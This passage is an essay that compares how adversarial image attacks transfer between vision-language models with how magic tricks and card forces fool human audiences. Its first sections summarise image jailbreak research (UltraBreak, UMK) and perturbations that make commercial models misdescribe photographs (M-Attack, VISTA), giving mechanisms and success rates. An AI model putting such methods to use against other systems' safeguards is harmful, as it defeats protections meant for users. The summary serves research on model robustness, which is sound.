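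Cui, Li and colleagues (*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, 2026) also attribute poor transfer to overfitting and a jagged loss surface. Their attack, UltraBreak, restricts the search to smooth patterns that still work when the picture is moved, turned or resized. It also rewards replies with the right meaning instead of one exact wording, which smooths the loss surface. They built a single picture on Qwen2-VL and compared it with UMK, an earlier attack that optimises a picture and a text suffix together. The table gives average success rates in percent on models other than the source model.

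| Requests and target models | No attack | UMK | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench, five open models | 40.6 | 20.0 | 71.1 |
| AdvBench, five open models | 6.0 | 5.2 | 52.2 |
| MM-SafetyBench, five open models | 35.1 | 21.8 | 58.5 |
| Milder mixed set, three commercial models | 20.0 | 14.6 | 32.3 |

UMK succeeded on 97.8% of the SafeBench requests on its source model, but on other models it did worse than no attack. UltraBreak succeeded less often on the source model, at 81.6%, but far more often than UMK on other models. Its gains were smaller on commercial models. The success rate rose from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku, all of which are small, inexpensive models.

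UltraBreak also rewords the request, which accounts for some of its success. On four open models, the new wording alone succeeded on 41% of SafeBench requests and 25% of AdvBench requests. Adding the picture raised these rates to 72% and 58%. The picture's effect was clearest on Qwen2.5-VL, where it raised success on AdvBench from 0.4% to 36%.

Removing the restrictions on the search cut average transfer on SafeBench from 72% to 52%, while success on the source rose from 82% to 90%. Overfitting would produce this pattern, although on AdvBench success on the source also fell. The experiment is also relevant to the conjecture about freedom, since transfer was higher when the search was restricted. Cui and colleagues did not test the Prismatic models, so nobody knows whether UltraBreak would succeed where the 2024 study's attacks failed.

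One of UltraBreak's open targets, LLaVA-v1.6, fulfilled 80% of SafeBench requests and 21% of AdvBench requests without any attack. Lin and colleagues also used this model as a target, and in their tests ordinary image jailbreaks succeeded about half the time on three models with connectors. Some of those successes probably reflect weak safety training.

### Making commercial models misdescribe a picture

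Other attacks try to make the model misidentify an image rather than bypass its refusals. The attacker alters a photograph until several open image encoders give it nearly the same activations as a different photograph. The attack succeeds if a commercial model then describes the second photograph instead of the first. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced one such method, M-Attack, and reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

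*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) tested M-Attack and its own method, VISTA, on newer models. VISTA covers parts of the photograph, checks how an open model's description changes, and concentrates the perturbation on the parts that affect the description most. The table compares these results with Lin and colleagues' jailbreak rates, all in percent. The jailbreak rates are ranges over three sets of requests, and the attacker could try up to 100 pictures per request.

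| Attack | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image jailbreak | 0–1 (GPT-5) | 4–16 (2.5 Pro) | 1–3 (Sonnet 4) |
| FORCE, a jailbreak designed to transfer | 1–3 (GPT-5) | 6–19 (2.5 Pro) | 1–5 (Sonnet 4) |
| M-Attack, misdescription | 96 (GPT-5) | 81 (3.5 Flash) | 9 (Sonnet 4.6) |
| VISTA, misdescription | 93 (GPT-5) | 81 (3.5 Flash) | 64 (Sonnet 4.6) |

The gap on GPT-5 is large, but jailbreaks and misdescriptions are judged by different standards. A misdescription counts as a success if its similarity to the description of the second photograph reaches 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. M-Attack met this standard on GPT-5 for 96% of pictures, but only 24% of the descriptions covered all three keywords chosen for the second photograph. The attacks also used different source models, a single vision-language model for the jailbreaks and a group of encoders for the misdescriptions.

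Newer commercial models remain vulnerable. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, improved M-Attack by averaging gradients over many crops of the picture. With only CLIP encoders as source models, the improved attack succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. It changed pixel values by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. With a limit of 4, every attack they tried was weak on the two GPT models.

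### Why misdescription transfers better

A misdescription attack only has to fool the encoder, and encoders have much in common. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) notes that LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, OpenFlamingo and one version of BLIP-2 all use the same CLIP encoder. In its tests, pictures made to fool a classifier also put the attacker's chosen object into captions about 30% of the time. Different encoders still learn from similar pictures and captions, so they probably share many of the faint features that transfer between classifiers.

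The connector should also be less of an obstacle to attacks that change what a picture seems to show. Developers train connectors to convey what a picture shows, so if the encoder represents a dog as a boat, almost any connector will convey a boat to the language model. A jailbreak picture, however, has to produce activations that change the language model's behaviour, and these may have no ordinary meaning for another connector to preserve. UltraBreak fits this account because its restricted search produced patterns resembling letters, which many vision-language models learn to read.

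Safety training does little to stop attacks that make a model misdescribe an image, since describing a photograph of a boat is harmless. More reasoning doesn't help much either, because the language model reasons from false information. Zhao and colleagues' attack succeeded 98% of the time on o3, which can reason about images. The model sometimes detected odd marks in the picture but still described what the attacker wanted.

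This explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it directly by building both kinds of attack on the same source models, with the same limit on pixel changes, and trying them on the same targets.

### Transfer between a pair of models, for a given goal

As with classifiers, it is easier to cause any error than a specific one, so the same pictures can transfer well for one goal and badly for the other. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports that M-Attack fooled Claude 3.5 on 52% of pictures but produced the description the attacker wanted on only 7%. The paper's own method raised these rates to 67% and 26%.

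The target model matters just as much, and the same attack can do much better or worse on a developer's newer model. M-Attack's success rate was 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one study and 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5 in another, while on OpenAI's models it fell from 96% on GPT-5 to 40% on GPT-6 Astra. The studies used different judges and somewhat different sources, but those differences are unlikely to explain such large changes in opposite directions. New image encoders might explain them, but outsiders can't check.

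A transfer rate therefore depends on the source model, the target model and the attacker's goal, and is weak evidence of how secure the target is in general. GPT-5 resisted nearly all the transferred image jailbreaks in one study but misdescribed nearly all the altered photographs in another.

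## Why one magic trick fools most of an audience

A magic trick usually fools most of an audience, even though the magician doesn't adapt it to each spectator. The standard explanation is that human minds work alike. If everyone has the same narrow attention, fills in the hidden parts of a scene in the same way and expects objects to move as they usually do, a method that fools one person should fool most others. Researchers similarly attribute the transfer of adversarial attacks between image classifiers to features that separately trained networks share.

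### The argument from reliability

Ronald Rensink, a psychologist who studies visual attention, observes that the stage duo Penn and Teller can trick thousands of people at once. He argues that this suggests their tricks act on something central to human minds (Hurt, 2021, *What Magic Can Teach Us About the Human Mind*).

Camí, Gomez-Marin and Martínez (2020) state in *On the cognitive bases of illusionism* that established routines work on practically everyone in an audience. They base this partly on their own experience as magicians and give no audience counts. They propose that every trick relies on hiding things from the senses, on one or more of seven cognitive phenomena, or on both. The seven are the impression that experience is continuous, the ease with which people process familiar things, attention, perception, memory for events, subliminal effects and quick intuitive decisions.

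Camí and colleagues contrast two old tricks. In the cups and balls, which Seneca described about two thousand years ago, balls seem to jump between upturned cups, and the trick still amazes people. In the 19th century the magician Robert-Houdin lit thousands of candles at once, but that trick worked only because the audience knew nothing about electricity. They conclude that a trick lasts if it depends on how people perceive and move, and dies out if it depends on what a particular public doesn't know.

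Fooling most of an audience is only weak evidence that their minds work alike. When a hand hides a coin, everyone misses it because the hand blocks their view, even if their minds work differently. Tricks whose method is in plain view are better evidence, as are tricks that make people see something that never happened.

### Missing what is in plain view

People usually look at what they attend to, which psychologists call overt attention. They can also attend to one thing while looking at another, which is called covert attention. When people are attending to something else, they often miss something obvious in front of them, a failure called inattentional blindness.

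Gustav Kuhn, a psychologist and magician, designed a trick with Benjamin Tatler to study this. Barnhart and Goldinger (2014), in *Blinded by magic*, describe how it works:

1. The magician puts a cigarette in his mouth the wrong way round and picks up a lighter.
2. He notices the mistake and turns the cigarette round. While the spectator watches this, he drops the lighter into his lap.
3. He opens his hand to show that the lighter has gone. At the same moment he drops the cigarette into his lap, in full view against a dark shirt.
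4. He snaps his fingers and shows that the cigarette has gone too.

Kuhn performed the trick live for 20 people, and only two saw the cigarette fall. When he repeated the trick, they all saw it fall, but only four moved their eyes to it as it fell. The people who saw the drop had been looking in much the same places as those who missed it. Covert attention therefore seemed to matter more than where they looked.

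But the cigarette was visible for only about 0.14 seconds, and it takes at least 0.15 seconds to plan and make an eye movement, so nobody had time to react to the fall by looking at it. *Misdirection in magic* (Kuhn, Tatler and colleagues, 2008) used a video in which the fall lasted about 0.24 seconds. Again, people's chance of noticing it did not depend on how far away they were looking. But those who noticed moved their eyes towards where the cigarette fell much earlier than those who didn't, which suggests that their attention reached it two or three eye movements before their gaze did. Telling people about the trick beforehand also made them more likely to notice.

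Some people might have worked out the method and then believed they had seen it. To check this, Kuhn and John Findlay filmed a simpler trick in which only a lighter vanishes, and digitally erased the falling lighter from a second version. Nobody who watched the edited version reported seeing the lighter fall, although 40% correctly guessed how it had vanished. People can evidently tell what they saw from what they inferred, at least in this trick.

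Barnhart and Goldinger designed a trick with a slower secret move. A coin lies under one of two napkins, and while the magician shows the inside of a cup, a hidden string pulls the coin across the table to the other napkin. The coin is visible for about 0.55 seconds. The researchers asked people which napkin the coin was under, rather than whether they had seen anything, and 18 of 33 named the wrong one. This time, those who noticed the coin and those who missed it looked in different places during the move, so gaze seems to matter if people have time to shift it.

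The largest of these experiments compared several kinds of misdirection on the same secret move. Hergovich and Oberfichtner (2016), in *Magic and Misdirection*, showed 120 people a cups-and-balls routine in which the magician puts a large green ball into a cup, with the ball in full view for 0.10 to 0.13 seconds. Each person saw one of five versions twice. The table gives the percentage who could not explain how the ball got there.

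| What the magician did during the secret move | First showing | Second showing |
|---|---|---|
| Kept looking at the middle of the table | 4 | 0 |
| Looked to the other side | 38 | 13 |
| Looked into the camera | 54 | 4 |
| Revealed a red ball on the other side | 54 | 17 |
| Revealed the red ball and looked at it | 67 | 29 |

Almost everyone could explain the move when nothing distracted them, so the ball was not too fast or too small to see. With only 24 people per version, it is uncertain how the four distractions rank, but even the weakest clearly worked. When the magician looked into the camera or revealed the red ball without looking at it, people looked at the area of the secret move for about as long as they did without a distraction, yet more than half could not explain the move. This is good evidence that misdirection can work on covert attention alone.

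The percentages don't measure perception exactly. Only 66% of the people who gave the right explanation said they had seen the move rather than suspected it, although some of the others had seen it but thought the question was a trap. Hergovich and Oberfichtner had also deliberately made the move easy to catch, so that some people would notice it and others wouldn't.

People also misjudge how they spotted a magician's method. *Magic and cognition* (De Lucas and Duñabeitia, 2026), a review of 55 experimental studies, describes one that used four tricks. People who spotted the method tended to believe they had been looking straight at it, but eye-tracking showed that most had seen it out of the corner of their eye.

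### Audiences that blink together

A magician facing hundreds of people needs them all to be inattentive at the same moment. In another experiment covered by De Lucas and Duñabeitia, researchers recorded people's blinks as they watched a trick. The viewers' blinks were highly synchronised and clustered around the magician's secret actions, not the moments when something impossible seemed to happen.

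People tend to blink when their attention relaxes, and magicians try to create such moments. Kuhn and colleagues list several in their taxonomy of misdirection. Spectators relax after a joke or a climax, and they pay little attention before they think a trick has begun. To make a lighter vanish, a magician can get rid of it during an aside to the audience and only then pretend to eat it, so the hand is already empty when spectators start watching it closely.

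The blinks are unusually direct evidence that spectators respond alike, because they show what different people do at each moment, not just whether the trick fooled them. But they don't show that blinking hides the method. Viewers may blink when the magician has made a moment look unimportant, and they might miss the secret action even with their eyes open.

### Seeing a ball that nobody threw

In the vanishing ball illusion, a magician twice throws a ball into the air and catches it. The third time, the magician makes the same movement and looks up as if following the ball, but keeps it hidden in the hand. Many spectators see the ball leave the hand, rise and disappear in mid-air.

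The psychologist Norman Triplett tried a version on schoolchildren more than a century ago, and about half of them saw the ball rise and vanish. He thought the cause might be an afterimage left on the retina by the earlier throws. Kuhn and Michael Land tested the illusion again in 2006 on 38 people, as Jarrett (2006) reports in *Magic trick fools us but not our eyes*. Half of them watched the usual version. The other half watched the same throws and hand movement, but the magician looked at the hand hiding the ball during the fake throw. The illusion worked on 13 people (68%) in the first group and 6 (32%) in the second.

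Kuhn later pointed out, in Nautilus' *A Magician Explains Why We See What's Not There*, that if afterimages caused the illusion, both versions should have been equally effective, because the earlier throws were the same. In a further experiment with no real throws, nearly a third of viewers still saw the ball rise. Adding real throws beforehand raised this share. Expectation therefore seems to come from both a lifetime of watching people throw things and the examples of the last few seconds.

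The illusion did not affect people's eye movements in the same way as their experience. Most viewers said they had watched the ball the whole time, but recordings of their gaze showed that they often looked at the magician's face.

In another experiment, a magician pretended to toss a coin into the air. Adding the right sound made more people see the coin rise and vanish, but it did not make the experience more intense for them. In *The Phantom Vanish Magic Trick* (Tompkins, Woods and Aimola Davies, 2016), people watched silent videos in which a magician mimed making something disappear. About a third reported seeing an object that had never been there, and most of them named something like the objects in earlier videos they had just watched.

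These results support the idea that people share expectations, since different people saw the same non-existent event. Similar expectations make an illusion likely but don't guarantee it. About a third of viewers did not see the ball rise even in the most convincing version, and about two-thirds saw no phantom object.

### How the French Drop works

In the French Drop, people can't see the secret move because the magician's fingers hide it. The magician holds a coin at the fingertips of one hand and brings the other hand over, with the thumb and first finger ready to take it. Once the fingers of the second hand cover the coin, the magician lets it fall into the palm of the first hand while the second hand closes as if around the coin and moves away.

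Covering the coin hides the method, but spectators must also believe that the coin has changed hands. In *Magically deceptive biological motion*, Phillips, Natter and Egan (2015) suggest that they believe it because taking the coin is the obvious purpose of the movement, and because people tend to mentally complete a smooth movement when part of it is hidden. The magician Teller suggested to them that muscle tension also contributes. A hand holding a coin is tenser than an empty one, so a magician can make the transfer more convincing by tensing the hand that pretends to take it.

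Phillips and colleagues filmed an expert with more than ten years' practice and a novice with a week's training. Each either pretended to pass a coin from one hand to the other or really passed it, and 13 students said which hand held it at the end. Guessing would give 50%. The students were right 74.2% of the time for the novice and 55.9% for the expert, so they could barely tell the expert's false transfers from real ones. Showing them the answer after each clip did not help.

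The students tended to assume a trick, and often said that the coin had stayed put when it had really moved, so they didn't necessarily believe the expert's false transfers. The sleight removed the visible difference between real and false transfers. In a theatre, a performer also has to prevent suspicion by other means, because a spectator who suspects every transfer is already close to working out the method.

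### Filling in what is hidden

When one object covers part of another, people still see the covered object as whole. Psychologists call this amodal completion, and magicians use it often. In the linking rings trick, one of the metal rings has a gap, which the magician covers with a hand. As Camí and colleagues explain, spectators automatically see a complete ring and never wonder what is under the fingers. In tricks with balls, a hollow half-shell can pass for a solid ball because the visible curve is enough to make people see a sphere.

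People still see the sphere after they learn about the shell. The opposite illusion, in which the space behind an object looks empty, also persists. In one experiment that De Lucas and Duñabeitia review, people who discovered the secret of such a trick did not rate it as significantly less magical.

Misdirection of attention is less resistant to knowledge than amodal completion. Everyone saw Kuhn's cigarette fall at the second showing, and in Hergovich and Oberfichtner's experiment the share who could not explain the trick dropped from 43% to 13%. Repetition weakens tricks based on amodal completion much less. Kuhn and colleagues explain that spectators can usually direct their attention on purpose but have less control over other perceptual processes.

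Illusions that persist even when spectators know about them are the best evidence that people share a mental architecture, because spectators can't avoid them by watching differently. A trick based on attention also requires spectators to follow the magician's story. Someone who ignores the story and watches the hand the magician is drawing attention away from may see how the trick is done.

Completion may not depend on sight. De Lucas and Duñabeitia took three tricks with flexible materials such as rope and made versions that people could follow without seeing them. In one, the magician appears to cut a rope in half but really cuts a small piece off one end. They report that the non-visual versions seemed about as magical as the originals, and conclude that the tricks work by giving people a false mental picture of the rope rather than by deceiving their eyes. This is plausible for rope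 tricks, though the researchers chose all three because they already suspected that the tricks worked this way.

### Shared limits of memory and reasoning

Spectators can see everything they need to work out a trick and still not work it out. In the Princess Card Trick, they look at a few playing cards and each silently picks one. The magician then seems to remove one card and show the rest, but has actually replaced them all, so every spectator finds their own card gone. People remember the card they picked but not the others, so they don't notice that the whole set is different.

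The trick works on many different people because it relies only on a limit of short-term memory they all share. Spectators pick different cards, but the magician doesn't need to know which, because the method works whichever card they choose.

Reasoning can fail in a predictable way too. In an experiment described in the 2026 review, people watched a card trick whose secret was that all the cards were identical. Hearing one false and unlikely explanation kept many of them from finding the real one. When the researchers ruled out the false explanation and invited people to look for another, 80% still failed to find the secret.

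People also share ideas about how objects behave, and some of these develop very early in life. Adults found tricks more surprising when they broke physical principles that children learn earlier, such as the rule that objects don't cease to exist. This may help explain why a vanishing coin surprises people without any explanation, while Robert-Houdin's candle trick needed an audience unfamiliar with electricity.

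### Techniques that made no difference

If magicians understood why their tricks work, their handbooks would be a good guide to what spectators have in common. In *Visual Cognition and the Science of Magic*, Cole and Millett (2023) tested that understanding with eight experiments, six of them on the French Drop, a coin sleight. They filmed the sleight with and without techniques that magicians consider important, showed each person one video and asked where the coin was. The table gives the number of people, out of 48 per video, who named the empty hand.

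| Technique | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the magician's face and gaze | 9 | 9 |
| Looking at the empty hand instead of the hand with the coin | 12 | 14 |
| Moving only the empty hand instead of both hands | 11 | 9 |
| Moving only the empty hand instead of only the hand with the coin | 13 | 12 |
| Tensing the empty hand, then opening it | 3 | 9 |
| Tensing the empty hand and keeping it closed | 11 | 13 |

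None of the differences was statistically significant, and in half of the experiments fewer people named the empty hand when the magician used the technique. The other two experiments tested whether instructions containing the syllable "king" make people choose a king from a pack, and found no clear effect. Across all eight experiments, Cole and Millett calculated that the data favoured no effect over the magicians' theories by almost seven to one.

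Each experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. With 48 people per video and about a fifth of them naming the empty hand, a technique would have to raise that share by more than 25 percentage points to show up reliably. Across all six experiments, people named the empty hand 20% of the time with the techniques and 23% without them, with a margin of error of about seven points on the difference. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, at least in these videos.

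A more serious problem is that the sleight rarely succeeded. In the first five experiments, only 21% of people named the empty hand, far fewer than would have by guessing. Cole and Millett suggest this happened because the videos ended with the magician opening the empty hand. A spectator who fully believed in the transfer could then have worked out that the coin must be in the other hand, so the question may have measured reasoning rather than belief. But in the sixth experiment, the hand stayed closed and the share rose only to 25%. People who know they are watching a magician with a coin may expect a trick, as the students in the study by Phillips and colleagues did.

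Cole and Millett argue that attention can't matter in the French Drop because the magician's hand hides the coin's fall, even from someone staring at exactly the right spot. In Kuhn's cigarette trick, by contrast, anyone who attended to the cigarette could see it. Their argument explains why directing attention away from the coin should do little, but not why the magician's gaze also failed to make the false transfer more believable, when it roughly doubled the success of the vanishing ball trick.

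Hergovich and Oberfichtner suggest that a magician's gaze can either distract spectators from a real event or suggest an event that never happened, but may not do both at once. They add that misdirection can bring no further benefit if the sleight is already good enough. In their own routine, the secret move was visible, and the magician's sideways look raised the share of people who missed it from 4% to 38%.

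### Why magicians can be wrong about their own tricks

Teller's explanation of one famous routine also failed a test. He was in a diner, playing with an upturned glass and balls of paper napkin. He tipped a ball off the glass into one hand while his other hand slipped a second ball under the glass. He found the falling ball so distracting that he didn't notice his other hand move. Penn and Teller built the routine, a version of cups and balls with transparent cups, around this discovery.

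For *Perceptual elements in Penn & Teller's "Cups and Balls" magic trick* (2013), Rieiro, Martinez-Conde and Macknik filmed Teller performing the trick in several ways. Viewers were worse at noticing the secret ball when Teller put the first ball on the table, or when it stuck to the cup, than when it fell. Lifting the ball drew their eyes furthest from the secret move. The falling ball was therefore not the best distraction, contrary to what Teller had thought, though the experiment had only seven participants.

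Barnhart and Goldinger's experiment with the coin and napkins contradicted another piece of common advice. Many magicians perform an action honestly a few times before the deceptive version, so that spectators accept it as normal. When people saw the trick without any earlier videos, 55% missed the moving coin. After three videos in which the coin stayed where it was, only 18% missed it. Barnhart and Goldinger think that people had learned to remember only the coin's starting place, which left them with spare attention. But the researchers also asked after every video where the coin was, which trained people to keep track of it, and no stage magician would do that.

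Magicians usually improve a trick by trial and error, so they can perfect it without knowing why it works. They change the wording, timing, gaze and hand movements, and keep the versions that audiences respond to well. This can produce a very effective routine, but it does not show which parts matter. Automated search for jailbreak suffixes has the same limitation, since it finds text that works without showing why.

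Magicians also have reasons to give wrong explanations. Cole and Millett note that people overestimate their control over events, and that some magicians claim to use subtle psychology when the real method is something like a hidden compartment. The two factors that 91 surveyed magicians rated most important to one card force turned out to have no effect. A trick can succeed even when the magician's explanation of it is wrong, so its success is poor evidence for that explanation. Camí and colleagues relied partly on such explanations to draw up their list of seven phenomena, so the list is better read as a set of hypotheses.

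### How strong the evidence is

De Lucas and Duñabeitia found that most of the studies were small, with a median of 50 participants. If a trick fools 70% of 50 people, the true share could easily be anywhere from 57% to 83%. The reviewers judged 14 of the 55 studies to be of relatively high quality, 34 to have moderate problems and 7 to have serious ones.

The reviewers consider the research on attention the most consistent, because several laboratories have found that people can look near a secret action and still miss it. This research also includes five of the seven studies with serious problems. Its main finding is probably right, since different tricks and measures support it, but the exact percentages are less reliable. The reviewers did not find clear support for the idea that magicians have special psychological knowledge.

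Most of the participants were university students, and 30 of the 55 studies were British or American. This is a narrow basis for claims about all people, since those of other ages, cultures or levels of expertise may respond differently.

None of these experiments confirmed that tricks work on practically everyone. The closest was Kuhn's live performance, in which 18 of 20 people missed the cigarette. The lower rates are partly deliberate, because researchers who want to compare two versions of a trick need some people to catch it. They also tend to show a single sleight on a screen, often to people who know they will have to answer questions. A stage magician can combine several methods, so a spectator who sees through one may still fall for the next. Full routines may therefore fool a larger share of people than the tricks in these experiments did, but nobody can work out how much larger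 from tests of single sleights.

Most of the attention experiments also used only one trick, so they can't show whether the people who caught it were more observant than the rest or happened to attend to the right place at the right time. Spectators may be even more alike than the percentages suggest if those people were just lucky. But if the same people catch one trick after another, whether a trick transfers must depend partly on differences between spectators.

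## How reliably magicians steer a spectator's choice

When a magician invites someone to pick any card, the choice is often less free than it feels. A force is a procedure that leads the spectator to a card, number or object the magician chose beforehand. It is the closest thing in magic to a targeted attack on a model, because the magician aims for one outcome and any other counts as a failure. Researchers can therefore measure how often a force succeeds and compare that rate with chance.

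Pailhès, Rensink and Kuhn, in *A Psychologically Based Taxonomy of Magicians’ Forcing Techniques*, count a force as successful only if it changes the decision or its outcome and the spectator still feels free and in control. They distinguish decision forces, which push the spectator towards one option, from outcome forces, which let the spectator choose freely but make the choice irrelevant to the outcome. Some decision forces make one card the easiest to see or take, and others rely on common preferences or suggestion.

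### Cards that are easiest to see or take

In the riffle force, the magician flips through a deck in front of the spectator, who silently chooses a card. The magician lets the intended card show for longer than the rest. *Influencing choice without awareness* (Olson, Amlani and colleagues, 2015) tested this on campuses and streets in Vancouver, with a professional magician who took about half a second to flip through the deck. Of 105 spectators, 103 (98%) chose the intended card, and 91% of those 103 said they had chosen freely.

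The 98% rate applies to forces that the magician carried out correctly, because the researchers excluded three trials with handling errors and the first trial of each day. It also includes the 8% of spectators who named the other card of the same value and colour, which was not in the deck. The researchers assumed these spectators had misread the suit.

When the magician asked 61 spectators why they had picked their card, 32 could give no reason. Eight said its colour was bright, an answer some people gave even for a black card.

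The force was much weaker on a computer. Olson and colleagues showed 43 students 28 rapid series of 26 cards. In each series, one card stayed on screen for 150 milliseconds and the others for 20 to 70. The students chose the card shown longest 30% of the time, compared with 4% by chance. The researchers suggest that the screen lacked the social pressure of a live trick, or that their timing was not ideal.

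Spectators feel forced to choose a card if it stays in view too long. For *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose?* (2013), Shalom, de Sousa Serro and colleagues filmed 103 riffles and showed them to 20 people. Differences in how long a card was visible had no effect below 120 milliseconds. Between 120 and 200 milliseconds, a card's chance of being chosen rose almost tenfold, to about 10%, and people felt as free as before. Above 200 milliseconds, people chose the card even more often, but they also felt forced.

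People seem less suspicious in front of a live magician. On a scale from 0 (free) to 1 (forced), viewers of the films gave an average rating of 0.46, while 31 people who met the magician in a shopping mall gave an average of 0.13. This may be why most spectators felt no influence even though Olson and colleagues' magician showed one card so clearly.

In the mall, the riffle force worked on 14 of the 31 spectators (45%). The classic force, in which the magician times the handling of the deck so that the intended card reaches the spectator's fingers as they take one, worked on 17 (55%). Spectators felt about as free when a force had worked as when it had failed. Both forces worked on 8 people, close to the 7.7 we would expect if falling for one made a person no more likely to fall for the other. With so few people, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate link.

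In the simpler position force, the magician lays four face-down cards in a row and asks the spectator to push one forward. Most right-handed people find the third card from their left the easiest to reach. Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, tested two groups of 100 people, and 55% of the first group and 48% of the second pushed that card, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Magicians know this force well, and 91 of them had estimated its success rate at 57% on average.

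A small change of wording weakened the effect. In the second group, 60% of the people asked to "push a card" took the third one, but only 36% of those asked to "choose a card, and then push it" did. Many who took another card said they had first thought of the third and then changed their minds. People who took the third card felt no less free than the others. In the first group, those who took it guessed that 40% of people would do the same, but 55% did.

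### Common preferences and suggestion

Some forces don't require the magician to lay out cards, only to ask the spectator to name something. Pailhès, Rensink and Kuhn report that when people name a number from 1 to 10, a quarter say 7. The most popular playing card is the ace of spades, and the most popular "pretty flower" is a rose. However, people are surprisingly good at judging how many others would give the same answer, so a spectator may not be impressed when the magician guesses it.

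Suggestion can make a less popular answer come to mind. The British illusionist Derren Brown devised a force for the three of diamonds, in which the magician asks the spectator to picture a card on an imaginary screen. While speaking, the magician draws a diamond shape with both hands, points to three places in the air and calls the card's colour bright and vivid. In *Influencing choices with conversational primes*, Pailhès and Kuhn performed it for 90 people, and 16 (17.8%) thought of the three of diamonds. None of the 23 people who saw it without the cues did.

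The force mostly affected the number. Threes of any suit made up 39% of the choices, compared with the 8% expected by chance. Diamonds made up 33%, not significantly more than the expected 25%. The force worked about equally well live and on video. People who thought of the three of diamonds rated their freedom at 84 out of 100 on average, compared with 80 for the others. Most people noticed at least some of the gestures, but those who did were no more or less likely to think of the intended card.

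In a later group of 240 people, 15.4% chose the three of diamonds, so the effect is probably real. Hafeez's *Replication Study* repeated the video version with 33 people, and only 1 of the 16 who saw the cues chose the card. Hafeez counts this as a successful replication, but a single hit is very weak evidence. A group of 16 would produce at most one hit about a fifth of the time if the true rate were 18%, and at least one hit about a quarter of the time if the cues did nothing. Cole and Millett also found that one verbal cue, the syllable "king", did not work.

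### When every choice leads to the same card

Equivoque, also known as the magician's choice, is an outcome force. The version that Pailhès, Kumari and Kuhn, in *The Magician’s Choice*, tested goes like this:

1. Four cards lie face down in a row. The magician wants the spectator to end up with the third.
2. The magician asks the spectator to touch two cards. If the third card is one of them, the magician takes away the other two. If it isn't, the magician takes away the two that the spectator touched.
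3. The magician asks the spectator to touch one of the two remaining cards. If it is the third card, the magician takes away the other one. If it isn't, the magician takes away the card that the spectator touched.
4. The magician pushes the last card forward and says that it is the spectator's card.

The trick depends on the word "touch", which leaves open whether the spectator is keeping a card or rejecting it. *Would you be impressed*, an article on using magic in chatbot conversations, gives a similar example, in which the magician asks whether red or black is "safe". The red cards stay in play whichever colour the spectator names, because the magician takes "red" to mean safe from being discarded and "black" to mean safe from being picked.

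A spectator who touches cards at random will touch the third card both times in a quarter of performances, and so choose it in the ordinary sense. In the other performances, the magician has to treat at least one touch as a rejection. Because the spectator always ends up with the intended card, the success rate doesn't show how convincing the trick is, so researchers have to measure whether people believe that their choices mattered.

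In the first experiment, 97 people rated their freedom to touch the cards they wanted at 80 out of 100, and the impact of their choices on the final card at 53. In the second, 50 people went through the procedure three times. They felt less free each time, but their sense of impact did not fall significantly. Nobody in either experiment worked out the method.

The third experiment added a comparison group, which helps in interpreting the rating of 53. It used four holiday destinations instead of cards, and all 84 people ended up with Paris. The researchers told 44 of them at the start that they would get Paris, and used equivoque on the other 40. The equivoque group rated their impact on the outcome at 62 and the informed group at 44. Neither group had any impact, so the informed group's 44 shows that the rating measures more than belief in the trick. A quarter of the informed group forgot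 being told and thought they had chosen Paris themselves. Stronger evidence for equivoque is that people who saw it three times still could not explain it.

People sometimes noticed the magician's inconsistency. In the equivoque group, agreement with having chosen the destination was 75 out of 100 when the magician treated both touches the same way, but 45 when the magician kept one choice and discarded the other. Part of this difference may come from people who wanted Paris and touched it both times.

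### A strong influence and a poor trick

If 1,000 people chose at random from 52 cards, about 19 would think of the three of diamonds. After watching the gestures of the priming force, about 178 would, which is nine times as many. But if the magician then announced the three of diamonds, the trick would still fail for about 822 of them.

A fairer way to compare forces is to calculate the share of people brought to the target among those who would otherwise have chosen something else. For the priming force, this is (178 − 19) out of (1,000 − 19), or 16%, assuming that the force drives nobody away from the target. The priming force's result of nine times chance is less useful for comparison, because a force with four cards can't do better than four times chance.

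| Force | People | Chose the target (%) | Chance (%) | Others brought to the target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priming | 90 | 18 | 2 | 16 |
| Riffle, on a computer | 43 | 30 | 4 | 27 |
| Position | 200 | 52 | 25 | 35 |
| Riffle, live (2013) | 31 | 45 | 2 | 44 |
| Classic | 31 | 55 | 2 | 54 |
| Riffle, live (2015) | 105 | 98 | 2 | 98 |

The priming force exploits a tendency in a population, so a magician can predict roughly how many people in a crowd will think of the target card, but not whether a particular person will. If 20 people each think of a card independently, the chance that at least one thinks of the three of diamonds is 98% with the force and 32% without it. The force is therefore reliable when a magician needs it to work on only one person in a group that size, but not when there is a single spectator.

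As with the attention experiments, testing each person once can't show whether everyone has a modest chance of thinking of the card or a minority are very likely to think of it. To find out, researchers would have to try to force several different cards on each person.

The forces that work on nearly everyone leave the spectator with almost no alternative. In the 2015 live experiment, the intended card was probably the only one that people could see clearly, and equivoque has only one possible ending. The weaker forces leave other options easily available, so the spectator can push the second card or think of the queen of hearts. The riffle force can be strong or weak, depending on how clearly the spectator can see the other cards.

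### Alternative endings

Most of the forces in the table fail with about half of spectators or more, yet magicians use several of them successfully because they prepare for failure. A spectator doesn't know which card the magician wanted, so a failed force doesn't have to look like a failure.

In the shopping mall routine, the magician tried two forces on each of 31 people, and 31 of the 62 attempts worked. After each miss, the magician still found the chosen card by sleight of hand, using methods such as a false shuffle or a card hidden in the palm. None of the spectators detected this, and each saw the magician find the right card twice.

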